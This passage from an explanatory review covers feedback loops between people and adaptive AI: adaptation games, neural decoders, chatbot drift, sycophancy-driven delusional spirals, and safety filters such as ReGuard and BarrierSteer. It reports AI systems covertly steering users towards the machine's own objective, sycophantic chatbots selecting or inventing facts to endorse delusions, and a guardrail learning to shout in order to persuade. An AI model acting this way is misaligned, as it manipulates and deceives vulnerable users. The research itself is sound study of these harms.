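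In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) found the same shift in games where the person, the AI or both controlled two numbers, with 30 people in each version. They reproduced the shift in simulation with a person who tests small moves and compares the results. A simulated person who followed the slope of their own cost, with the AI's action held fixed, would have ended up in the same place at every adaptation rate.

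The AI's cost was lowest at a middle rate, α = 0.01. As the rate rose, the outcome moved from one equilibrium to the other, passing close to the AI's optimum on the way. A developer who tuned the rate to suit the AI would have chosen 0.01, although people did better with faster adaptation. The researchers designed the game with this layout, so a middle rate won't always be best for the AI. But choosing between stable rates can mean choosing whether the person or the AI does better.

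Isa and colleagues also showed another group a small map of the costs around their cursor instead of a single cost. The extra information moved people towards the Nash equilibrium, which was the worse outcome for them. The map showed the cost of each move if the AI did not respond, so it was misleading when the AI adapted.

### A machine that steers

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted only its action. In the other two, Chasnov and colleagues let it adjust its policy, the rule that determines its action from the person's action.

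In one experiment, the machine shifted its action slightly between paired trials, measured how people reacted, and chose its best policy given that reaction. People then adapted to the new policy. The theory predicts that this process ends when each side correctly predicts how the other will respond, with a cost of about 0.060 for the person and 0.043 for the machine. The policies moved significantly in that direction, although the shift in actions was too small to confirm. So a machine that learned to anticipate its user ended up worse off than one that copied them.

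In the last experiment, the machine used the policy m = Lh, tried two slightly different values of L in each pair of trials, and then moved L in the direction that lowered its own cost. With this policy, the only linear term in the person's cost is (2/15 − 22L/75)h, which disappears at L = 5/11. The person's best action is then zero, which also minimizes the machine's cost. After ten pairs of trials, the machine's cost was statistically indistinguishable from its minimum, though L had not quite reached the predicted value.

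This took less than seven minutes of play. The machine never estimated what the person wanted, and people still responded sensibly to the costs they saw. Their cost at the machine's optimum is a fifth higher than when they lead, but a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium. So people in this game did better being steered than playing against a machine that didn't adapt, but this result depends on the game's particular formulas and doesn't hold in general.

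A machine can also steer for the person's benefit. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) presents an algorithm that brings similar games to the person's own optimum. In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, Isa (2026) uses an experiment with 80 participants to study a helper that observes people's actions but not their costs or preferences. This is closer to real life, where what a person wants isn't shown on a screen.

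### Decoders that learn with their users

Muscle and brain interfaces rely on decoders, software that translates electrical signals into movement, which often adapt while the user is still learning to control them. In *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, Gillam (2026) describes a University of Washington study of one such decoder. Fourteen people used their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target, and the decoder recalibrated about every 20 seconds. The team tested a slow version, which kept three-quarters of the old decoder at each recalibration, and a fast version, which kept a quarter. After a minute, 42 per cent of the original decoder remained in the slow version and less than 2 per cent in the fast one.

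In Orange's *Co adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*, people tracked the target better with the slow decoder than with the fast one. They also changed their own muscle strategy more, which suggests that the fast decoder had interfered with their learning.

This result and the cursor games, in which people did best with the fastest machine, involve different kinds of speed. A machine that instantly copies the person follows a fixed policy, which the person can learn. The fast decoder kept changing its policy, based on 20 seconds of noisy muscle signals. The most plausible reading of both results is that an interface should respond quickly but change its way of responding slowly.

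The finding about muscle strategy is less certain than the one about performance. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that the experiment measures the joint behaviour of user and decoder and can't isolate the user's part. Suppose someone contracts a muscle in proportion to the cursor's error, up to some maximum. A worse decoder produces larger errors, so the average contraction per centimetre of error falls, and the user seems to have changed strategy when they haven't. Real changes in strategy can also go undetected if they cancel out within a measurement window. Waggoner recommends adding small random changes to the decoder to help separate the two learners. The objection doesn't affect the tracking result, because the researchers measured tracking error directly.

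Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) prove in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, under the assumptions of their model, a user and a decoder that both learn can't do better than a user who learns to control the best possible fixed decoder. But nobody knows in advance which decoder that is, and it may not stay the best. Wilson, Stein and colleagues explain in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* that implants need frequent recalibration because changes in neural activity accumulate.

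One compromise is to freeze only part of the decoder. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports on a participant, T15, who at first calibrated a new cursor decoder every day. After day 654, T15 used one trained in advance on up to 44 earlier sessions. Calibration no longer changed the mapping from brain signals to cursor movement, but the system still measured the average level and spread of the signals each day and rescaled the signals accordingly. This gave T15 a constant mapping to learn while the software adjusted for drift in the signals.

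### Choices for the designer

A designer therefore has to choose two speeds. The interface can respond to each action as fast as its measurements allow, but its policy should change more slowly than people learn. To measure how fast people learn, the designer can freeze the policy for a random group of new users and see how long their performance keeps improving. If it levels off after a week, changing the policy every day is probably too often. A policy can also change too slowly, for example when someone's injury gets worse and yesterday's settings no longer work.

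The designer should freeze the policy during a task and change it at a natural break, as Benyon and Murray suggest. A longer freeze makes sense once the software's estimates have stopped changing. Estimates can settle quickly in simple physical tasks. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot that helps with wrist movements estimates how its user trades off effort against error, and for one representative participant the estimates settled in about 20 seconds. A writing assistant learning someone's taste in prose will need far longer.

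Some users may not need automatic adaptation. Benyon and Murray argue that complete novices should put some effort into understanding a system first, and that experts can learn to customise it themselves. They think adaptation is most useful for the large group in between, who use a system only occasionally and would find customising it an extra burden.

Notice of a change is most useful before it takes effect, while the user can still refuse it. The notice should describe how the system will behave from now on, including how it will respond to the user. "Your most-used commands will move to the top every Monday" lets people plan, but a preview of today's new menu has the same flaw as the cost map.

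Undoing a change should take one step, and the system should record that the user undid it. Otherwise the same data will produce the same change a week later, and the user and the software will be hunting again. Undoing is most useful in the first few days, because after a month the user has learned the new layout and would have to relearn the old one. Since many people never look for an undo button, the software should also check its own results. *A self-regulating adaptive system* (1987) describes a prototype that assessed whether its adaptations were achieving their purpose. A modern version could time a common task before and after a change, and reverse the change if people haven't recovered their old speed within two weeks.

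### How far this applies to AI assistants

An AI assistant that remembers its user's preferences forms the same kind of loop. The user learns how to phrase requests, while the assistant adapts to what the user seems to like. There is little direct evidence about this loop. François Bourquin, an AI specialist at Orange, says that developers who let AI write their code barely have time to read it, and concludes that the machine should wait for the human. That fits the decoder result, but it is one person's observation.

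The numbers from the cursor games don't carry over to AI assistants. Those sessions lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and the researchers chose each person's goal and displayed the cost continuously. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a difficult letter has several goals at once and may discover some of them along the way. Isa and colleagues acknowledge that in real settings the range of choices may be larger and the costs hidden.

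The steering method carries over better because it only requires the machine to try two policies, keep whichever better serves its own objective, and repeat. Companies already do this to large groups of users with A/B tests, as OpenAI did before it released the HH version of ChatGPT. An assistant could do the same to a single user by varying its tone from day to day and keeping whatever led to longer conversations. It would learn much more slowly than the machine in the game, since it might get only one noisy measurement a day, but the user would have no more reason to notice than the game's participants did.

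A company could measure how personalisation affects users' learning by randomly giving them an assistant with no, slow or fast personalisation. After two months, everyone would use the same unpersonalised version for a day. If the people who had fast personalisation now wrote worse requests than the others, the assistant's learning had probably replaced some of their own. Before that day, the company should also ask users with personalisation whether it was helping them do what they wanted, because an assistant can be easy to use and still steer them towards something else.

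## Conversational agents: drift and mutual reinforcement of beliefs

In a long conversation, a chatbot can drift from its instructions, for example by turning chatty when they call for a formal tone, and the user can come to believe something false. These problems are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. In control terms, the chatbot's drift and the user's belief are separate states.

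### How far the model drifts

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that drift keeps growing as a conversation gets longer. They compared several models with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which had the original goal and the same conversation so far. At each turn they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how differently two models rate the possible next words and is zero when their predictions are identical.

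In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points, in an academic tone and within a word limit. Over eight turns, the user's requests increasingly conflicted with these rules, starting with "Make it slightly more conversational" and later asking for a personal anecdote. In another task, language models played customers of a shop or an airline, and the researchers measured how far the models strayed from their assigned goals.

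Divergence went up and down but didn't grow steadily. To estimate the level it fluctuated around, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line:

change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below, and its expected change at −a/b is zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives an equilibrium of 20.4. When the researchers restated the original rules twice during the conversation, the estimated equilibrium fell to 17.6.

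This is weaker evidence for a stable equilibrium than it looks. The next D is the present D plus the change, or a + (1 + b)D, so the loop gain is 1 + b. With reminders, b was −2.44 and the gain was −1.44, so if D followed the fitted line, it would swing ever more widely around 17.6 instead of settling there. The measured divergences stayed within bounds, so the line is probably a poor fit. Eight turns contain only seven changes, and over so few turns even a quantity with no tendency to return to a fixed level would often produce a negative b. The larger Llama model had a b close to −1, which is also what random noise around a fixed level would give.

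Reminders didn't lower every estimate either, as the larger Llama model's equilibrium rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7. The results were more encouraging in the customer simulations, where reminders reduced average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent in all three models. An AI judge's rating of how well the models kept to their goals also rose, from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5, though drift sometimes resumed afterwards. Reminders therefore seem to help a little, and drift doesn't grow out of control within a few turns. But these models are now old, and we can't infer much from eight turns about a conversation as long as Allan Brooks's, which ran to more than a million words.

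More recent work tests how chatbots respond when a user keeps repeating a false claim, such as that a square has five sides. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that seven models affirmed such claims in 0.08 to 12.3 per cent of their responses, a roughly 150-fold difference between the best model and the worst. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same claim, which looks more like random variation around each model's average rate than a steady drift.

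### Why a rational user can spiral

Models of the user's belief give less comforting results. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who starts undecided between a true and a false view, say that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, picked in proportion to their current confidence. Someone who is 60 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 60 per cent of the time.
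2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the true view and a 40 per cent chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and may invent it.
4. The user updates their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

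Each report multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. An undecided user becomes at least 99 per cent sure of the false view after receiving 12 more reports for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from no sycophantic replies to only sycophantic ones. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users spiralled, because the chatbot confirmed whichever view happened to get ahead. It did this only by agreeing with the last thing the user said, without trying to persuade them.

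An obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing facts. A truthful chatbot can still choose which facts to mention, though. If the user voices the false view, the chatbot can find a fact to support it unless both facts support the truth, which happens 36 per cent of the time. It therefore backs the false view in 64 per cent of such rounds. If the user voices the true view, the chatbot reports a misleading fact only when it has nothing else, which happens 16 per cent of the time. A user with confidence q in the false view therefore receives a misleading fact with probability

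0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

This exceeds one half when q is above 71 per cent. Beyond that tipping point, the next fact is more likely to push the user deeper into the false belief than to pull them out. The same calculation for other levels of sycophancy gives:

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Tipping point if the chatbot invents facts | Tipping point if it is truthful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None |
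| 30% | 73% | None |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 54% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

A truthful chatbot is less likely to lead a user into false certainty, but it still can. When every reply is sycophantic, the user's chance of ever becoming 99 per cent certain of a falsehood is, by these formulas, about 15 per cent with a truthful chatbot and 50 per cent with an inventive one. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models were sycophantic in 50 to 70 per cent of cases, a range in which both kinds of chatbot have a tipping point. Even at 10 per cent, where neither does, they found significantly more spirals than with an impartial chatbot, because some flattery helps a run of misleading facts continue.

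The other remedy is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues simulated people who know exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but have to infer during the conversation how often it is sycophantic. Warning helps a great deal in the model. A general theorem about Bayesian updating implies that such users become 99 per cent certain of something false in at most about 1 per cent of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. But spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, because the chatbot is then still too informative for the user to dismiss. Heavier sycophancy was easier to detect and did less damage. For these users, a sycophantic chatbot that selected true information was more dangerous than one that made things up, because the selection was harder to detect.

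Real people probably gain much less from a warning than the simulated users do. Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they continued to spiral. On the other hand, the simulated users get facts only from the chatbot, not from friends, newspapers or doctors, so the model's percentages can't be used to estimate how often real users spiral.

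### When a belief splits in two

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, use a simpler equation that brings out the role of loop gain. The user's belief is H, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the false view, so H is zero when the user is undecided. The echo gain measures how strongly the chatbot's replies reflect the user's belief, and the flattery gain measures how strongly the user responds to being agreed with. Their product is a. If the user has no prior leaning either way, H changes at the rate

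aH − 2r sinh H

where r is the rate at which people switch between the two views when left to themselves. The function sinh H is almost equal to H when H is small but grows exponentially when H is large. Near zero, the rate is therefore about (a − 2r)H. If a is less than 2r, a slight leaning fades. If a is greater than 2r, the leaning grows until the second term catches up with the first. With r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1:

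| a | Where confidence in the false view settles |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 68% or 32% |
| 1.5 | 83.5% or 16.5% |
| 2.5 | 93% or 7% |

Above the threshold the loop is bistable, and a slight initial leaning or a chance remark determines which side the user ends up on. The belief moves away from the middle but stops well short of certainty. For it to settle at 99 per cent, *a* would have to be almost 11.

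Because the two gains multiply, either the designer or the user can stabilise the loop alone. At a = 1.5, cutting either gain by slightly more than a third is enough. Ghosh and colleagues assume that an informed user has a flattery gain close to zero, in which case warning users would be enough to stabilise the loop. Chandra and colleagues' result is a good reason to doubt that assumption, since some of their users spiralled despite being fully informed and perfectly rational.

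Weakening the loop below the threshold only lowers this user's confidence that they have been chosen to save the world to 50 per cent, which is still too high. Correcting the belief further takes outside evidence, which the model represents as a constant push towards the true view. At a = 1.5, a push of 0.2 lowers confidence in the false view only from 83.5 to 80 per cent, and confidence returns to its earlier level when the push ends. A push above about 0.33 removes the false resting point, so the belief crosses to the true side and stays there even after the push stops. At a = 2.5, the push has to be five times as strong to do this. It therefore makes sense to reduce the flattery first and present the evidence afterwards.

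Selective truth is also troublesome in this equation because evidence picked to match the user's belief no longer pushes in a fixed direction and instead adds to the gain. A loop with a gain of 0.8 from agreement and 0.4 from selected facts has a total gain of 1.2, which is above the threshold. To detect a chatbot that selects evidence this way, Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting several conversations from a neutral position, leaning slightly in a different direction each time. If the chatbot finds evidence for every leaning, the user shouldn't trust it on that subject. The researchers chose their parameters to illustrate the mechanism, so nobody yet knows the value of *a* for any real person.

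### How bounded drift and runaway belief can both occur

The two sets of results are compatible because beliefs can build up even when drift doesn't. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, the chatbot follows the same rule in every round, so its behaviour doesn't drift, yet users reach near-certainty because its effects on their beliefs accumulate.

Dongre and colleagues' measure of drift can also miss a problem entirely, because their reference model saw the same conversation as the model they were testing. If a conversation has become so strange that both models would go along with the user, the divergence between them stays near zero while both are wrong. A developer worried about false beliefs should therefore judge a chatbot's replies by a fixed standard, such as how often they endorse false claims, and measure users' beliefs separately.

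### Evidence from delusional users

Psychiatrists have long known of a condition called *folie à deux*, in which one person's delusion grows through a close relationship with another. Dohnány and colleagues argued in *Nature Mental Health* in 2026 that something similar can happen with chatbots. The user introduces a delusional idea, the chatbot validates it, the user's conviction grows, and the cycle repeats.

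Clinical understanding of "AI psychosis" is still developing. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) describes cases that centre on delusions, often grandiose ones, and typically lack the hallucinations and disordered thinking of other psychotic illnesses. Common themes of the delusions are a revelation or mission, the AI being conscious, and an intense romance with it. Some patients had a history of psychosis or mood disorder, used stimulants, were isolated or slept badly, but others had no psychiatric history.

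Such cases don't prove that the chatbot made anyone's condition worse. Television and radio have also supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. A person who was already becoming ill might have followed the same course with a different chatbot or without one.

The best evidence so far comes from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them and donated their chat logs. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026) found signs of sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages. A typical reply rephrased and extended what the user had said, then added that the user was unique and the idea had grand implications. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next three messages. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic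 message from either side. If the romantic messages caused some of that extra length, they reinforced the feedback loop in a second way, because a longer conversation gives every other link in the loop more time to act.

To find out who was influencing whom, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a statistical model to the order of about 390,000 messages from the 19 users' logs. It treats each message that endorses a delusion as a push that makes later endorsements more likely and then fades. Each of the four possible influences has its own strength and half-life:

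| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life, in messages from whoever is influenced | Average over the conversations (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users influenced the chatbot strongly, but the effect almost disappeared within a few replies. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest on average, roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion turning after the user has started it. Part of the difference arose because the chatbots endorsed delusions more often, in 28.6 per cent of their messages compared with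 15.3 per cent of users' messages, which gave their influence more opportunity to accumulate.

A version of the model without influence from chatbot to user fitted the data much worse. That supports a two-way loop, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots caused anything. When two parties spend an hour on a delusional subject, each one's messages will predict the other's, regardless of which one is leading the conversation. The software that labelled the messages agreed with human raters on only about two-thirds of the user messages it flagged, and the raters often disagreed among themselves. The study also had no logs from ordinary users for comparison, and at least ten of the 19 people had mostly used GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy.

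Experiments can test parts of the loop without inducing delusions. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with help from an AI. Ordinary chatbot feedback made people less likely to find the rule and more confident. People who received unbiased evidence were five times as likely to find it. This is good evidence that the mechanism in Chandra and colleagues' model affects real people, although people care much less about a puzzle than about a belief that they have a divine mission.

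Longitudinal trials haven't yet tested the loop itself. Neither the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues nor the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues used a chatbot that became more agreeable as the user became more convinced, and both were too small to detect rare illness. Researchers at Columbia University told Columbia Magazine that larger studies are needed to verify that chatbots fuel psychosis and to identify who is most vulnerable.

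### The transcript as memory

A chatbot's earlier messages can influence its later ones because it reads the whole conversation before each reply. A small test from November 2026 suggests that this makes chatbots hard to correct. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) ran conversations between simulated delusional users and three recent models, mostly Claude Haiku 5.5. Luthra tried telling the model to be honest, telling it that its replies had made the user more confident, and asking it to assess the conversation so far. Each attempt produced explicit pushback, but within a few turns, once the simulated user returned to the original theme, the model was affirming the delusion again.

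The models correctly criticised the same claims when Luthra presented them by themselves, so they were able to detect the problem. Luthra's best explanation is that a brief correction can't outweigh all the earlier replies in which the model agreed. The test didn't examine this explanation directly, but it fits Mehta and colleagues' finding from real conversations.

If the explanation is right, a model should stay sceptical when the replies already in the transcript are sceptical. This might reconcile two results that seem to conflict. 404 Media reports on an April 2026 test of five models in which the safer ones, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, became more cautious as conversations with an apparently delusional user went on. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave models 589 histories from the conversations of real users who had been harmed. Longer histories led to substantially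 more harmful responses, and newer or larger models weren't consistently better. The safer models in the first test were building on their own sceptical replies, while the models in the second were continuing conversations in which another chatbot had agreed with the user. The tests also differ in other ways, so this reading is only plausible. Developers should run both kinds of test, because a model that doesn't start a spiral may still respond badly when one is already under way.

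Tests should also use the product people use. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each and found that the same models behaved differently in a chat app than through the programming interface researchers normally test.

### Breaking the loop

Reducing sycophancy is the most promising correction because it lowers the gain at its source and prevents the early agreement that a chatbot's later replies would tend to match. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did, so progress is possible. Developers can reduce sycophancy through training, instructions or direct changes to a model's internal activity. Even partial progress seems worthwhile, since the tipping points disappear well before sycophancy reaches zero.

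A chatbot can be less sycophantic without contradicting the user. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, and their model covers only the effect of endorsements, not of refusals or corrections. A chatbot could decline to endorse a theory and suggest a test that the theory might fail, or a person qualified to check it.

That would bring in outside evidence, which has the best experimental support in the puzzle study. But it is hard to get evidence that wasn't selected to fit the user's belief, because a chatbot that searches the web for support will find some for almost any claim. Luthra's results suggest a fairly easy alternative. The software could send the claim, without the rest of the conversation, to a fresh copy of the model and show the user the answer. Earlier agreement with the user would not influence the copy's answer. The copy might still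 make the same factual errors as the original, and nobody has tested whether a deluded person would listen to it.

Reminders to the model are easy to add, but the effect of a single one apparently wears off. Repeating the reminder before every reply would turn a one-off correction into continuous feedback. The wording also matters. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) found that models were up to 4.5 times less likely to take safety measures for a distressed user when the distress was tied to a delusion. Telling the models to assess the user's distress made matters worse, but explaining how delusions work and how to respond to them closed the gap.

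California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors that they aren't talking to a human and should take a break. The reminders must appear at least once every three hours of continuous use. Brooks is an adult, so the rule wouldn't have covered him. If it had, it would have required up to a hundred reminders in his 300 hours.

A break by itself changes neither the chatbot's state nor the user's very much. The chatbot's influence on itself fades as messages accumulate, not as time passes, so a user who returns to the same conversation after a night's sleep finds the same transcript. The user's belief also fades slowly. At the rate Velez and colleagues measured for opinions about social media, a change in opinion shrinks by less than 3 per cent overnight, and delusions may well be more persistent. A break probably helps mainly because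 the user can sleep and see other people. Both address known risk factors, and friends can supply outside evidence.

Starting a new conversation does more because it clears the transcript. But it doesn't change the user's belief, and because users influence chatbots so strongly, a determined user could restart the loop within a few messages. Memory across conversations makes this easier, because the new conversation may begin with notes that treat the delusion as fact. Limiting memory would help, but deleting everything could remove a user's earlier mention of suicidal thoughts. A better rule might be to keep what users have said about their safety and circumstances and discard the chatbot's judgements of their ideas.

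Developers could test this without giving anyone a more dangerous chatbot than they already have. When a conversation passes a certain length, the software would randomly choose whether the chatbot continues with the full transcript, a summary that omits its endorsements, or no record of the earlier conversation. Anyone who showed signs of crisis would leave the trial and get the strongest safeguards available. If the chatbot is what keeps the drift going, it should endorse false claims much less often in the second and third groups, and the drop should last much longer than it did after Luthra's corrections. A survey a few weeks later could show whether users' belief in those claims had also weakened.

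## Safety filters and feedback steering inside language models

A safety filter checks each action that an AI proposes, such as a reply or a purchase, and replaces those that would lead towards a forbidden state. It can replace a chatbot's reply that endorses a delusion before the user reads it, while a developer would notice the reply only afterwards. Control engineers developed such filters for machines like cars and robots, and Bajcsy and Fisac extended them to AI systems that interact with people.

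### The filter and its theorem

Their filter has three parts:

- The fallback policy is a cautious way of behaving, with no aim except to avoid forbidden states.
- The monitor predicts whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after the proposed action.
- The intervention rule lets the action through if it passes this check, and otherwise substitutes one that does, such as the fallback's.

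Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a system that starts in a safe state never enters a forbidden one if the monitor predicts correctly and the person acts within the range the designer assumed. This holds however badly the AI ordinarily behaves. The filter allows an action only if the fallback would still keep the system safe afterwards, whatever the person did within that range. If the next proposed action fails this check, the filter switches to the fallback, which the previous check already showed would work.

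Suppose a designer wants late-night conversations to end within 60 minutes. The designer assumes that users spend at most 5 minutes on each reply, and the fallback needs three replies to end a conversation. The monitor can then approve an ordinary reply up to minute 40, because 5 minutes for that reply and 15 for the fallback bring the total to 60. A filter that looked only one reply ahead would keep approving ordinary replies until minute 55, when it would be too late for the fallback to finish on time.

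### When people leave the assumed range

If a user actually spends 8 minutes on each reply, the filter still approves an ordinary one at minute 40, and the conversation ends at minute 72. If the designer assumed 8 minutes instead, ordinary replies would have to stop at minute 28. If the designer assumed 20 minutes, the filter would never approve an ordinary reply. Allowing for a wider range of times extends the guarantee to more people but makes the AI less useful to everyone.

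The assumption is more likely to fail in long conversations. If a range covers 99.9 per cent of a user's responses, and each response is independent of the others, a conversation of 100 exchanges has a 9.5 per cent chance of containing at least one response outside it. The theorem then no longer rules out harm, though the response may not cause any.

Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that a designer could exclude reckless behaviour, such as knowingly taking a harmful action, from the range. That seems reasonable for a cooking assistant, but a suicidal user may act this way, so the narrower range leaves out some of the people who most need protection.

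When the system is a language model, the monitor and the fallback also have to be learned from data, and learned components make mistakes. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which can still allow very rare but disastrous events.

### Replacing an action instead of refusing

Most guardrails for language models classify outputs and block the ones that look unsafe. Blocking isn't always safe, for example when the AI is steering a car towards an obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a guardrail, ReGuard, that predicts where an action will lead and replaces it if necessary.

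ReGuard began as a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and was trained by reinforcement learning in simulators. Its reward depended on how close each run came to failure. In a driving run, for example, a larger minimum distance between the car and any obstacle earned a higher reward. ReGuard therefore learned from outcomes instead of the labeled text used to train an ordinary classifier.

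In one of their tasks, a shopping agent has to bring a cart under a $50 budget and can remove only a few items before checkout. Suppose the cart holds $80 of goods and the agent has three removals left. Removing the three most expensive items, at $15, $10 and $8, brings the total to $47. If the agent first removes a $2 item, the lowest total it can reach is $53. A guardrail that checked only the next step would approve the $2 removal because it lowers the total.

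On this task, ReGuard and the much larger GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the untrained version of ReGuard's base model succeeded with five. With so few carts, a difference of two is weak evidence.

The driving task is more informative. The AI reads a text description of a car's surroundings and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training on the task, reached it in 39.5 per cent. A filter given the car's true position reached it in 85.2 per cent, which is a rough upper limit.

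Pandya and colleagues also retrained Llama Guard, a widely used output classifier, to flag any action that would cause a crash at the next step. Agents using it crashed the least, but only because each refusal stopped the simulation, and they reached the goal no more often than unprotected agents. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped because the classifier flagged the danger too late for any recovery to work.

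ReGuard's monitor still falls well short of what the theorem requires. It flagged as unsafe only 56 per cent of the actions from which ReGuard's fallback would fail to recover.

In the third task the AI advises a driver, played by another language model. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct action each time, so it only had to put the advice into words. ReGuard succeeded in 84.9 per cent of runs with an ordinary driver, compared with 82.4 per cent for the untrained model. With a driver who heeded only advice that seemed urgent, the figures were 53.3 and 42.9 per cent. Correct advice therefore led to success much less often when the driver behaved differently, and the theorem's assumption about people has the same weakness.

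In another version, ReGuard gave advice only when its monitor flagged the driver's next action. The ordinary driver's success rate rose from 44.9 per cent without advice to 64.2 per cent with it, but ReGuard intervened at 62 per cent of the steps, which few human drivers would tolerate.

It also learned to stress the danger and put its advice in capital letters when the driver ignored calmer wording. This is useful when the advice is right. But a guardrail that works through a person has an incentive to persuade, and real drivers might learn to discount its warnings, which would create a new feedback loop.

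Applying the method to chatbots would also need a simulator that reliably detects when someone has been harmed. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that such simulators are still lacking for many kinds of AI agent. Harms from chatbots, such as the growth of a false belief, are much harder to simulate than a collision.

### Control barrier functions

A monitor that simulates the future is expensive. A control barrier function is a cheaper alternative that limits how fast a system can approach a boundary. The function b measures the distance to the limit. It is positive on the safe side, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. In steps, the rule is:

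next b ≥ (1 − α) × present b

Suppose the distance to the limit is 0.3 and α is 0.2, so the distance can shrink by at most 20 per cent per step. The next state must keep a distance of at least 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If the system proposes a state at 0.28, the filter leaves it unchanged. If it proposes one at 0.1, the filter makes the smallest change that brings the distance up to 0.24, and the step after that must keep at least 0.192. Even if the system approaches the limit as fast as the rule allows, it is still about 0.03 away after ten steps and never crosses the limit.

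The same rule moves a system that is already past the limit back toward it. At b = −0.3, the next value must be at least −0.24, so the violation shrinks by at least 20 per cent. A larger α lets the system approach the limit faster from the safe side but requires it to return faster from the unsafe side.

A safety filter's rule works only if the system can always satisfy it. A car that is already going too fast, for example, cannot satisfy the rule however hard it brakes. Engineers therefore have to prove that a permitted action exists in every state they want to cover.

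### Learning the limit from hidden states

For a car, engineers can write down b as a distance in metres. Nobody has a formula for the distance between a sentence and harm. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, instead learn b from a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word). Their method, BarrierSteer, works as follows:

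1. Run the model on responses that people or a classifier have labelled safe or unsafe, and record the hidden states.
2. Train a small neural network to give positive values for hidden states from safe responses and negative values for the rest.
3. While the model writes, evaluate this network at every token.
4. If the barrier rule fails, make the smallest change to the hidden state that satisfies it, and continue from there.

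A formula gives the change directly, so each correction takes about 2.4 milliseconds, compared with at least 140 milliseconds for the closest earlier method. The model's weights stay the same.

Tran and colleagues tested four models on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. They measured usefulness with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer:

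| Model | Harmful answers | MMLU | GSM8K | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 9 billion parameters | 19.5 → 0.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 | 28.0 → 32.0 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 51.2 → 0.8 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 |
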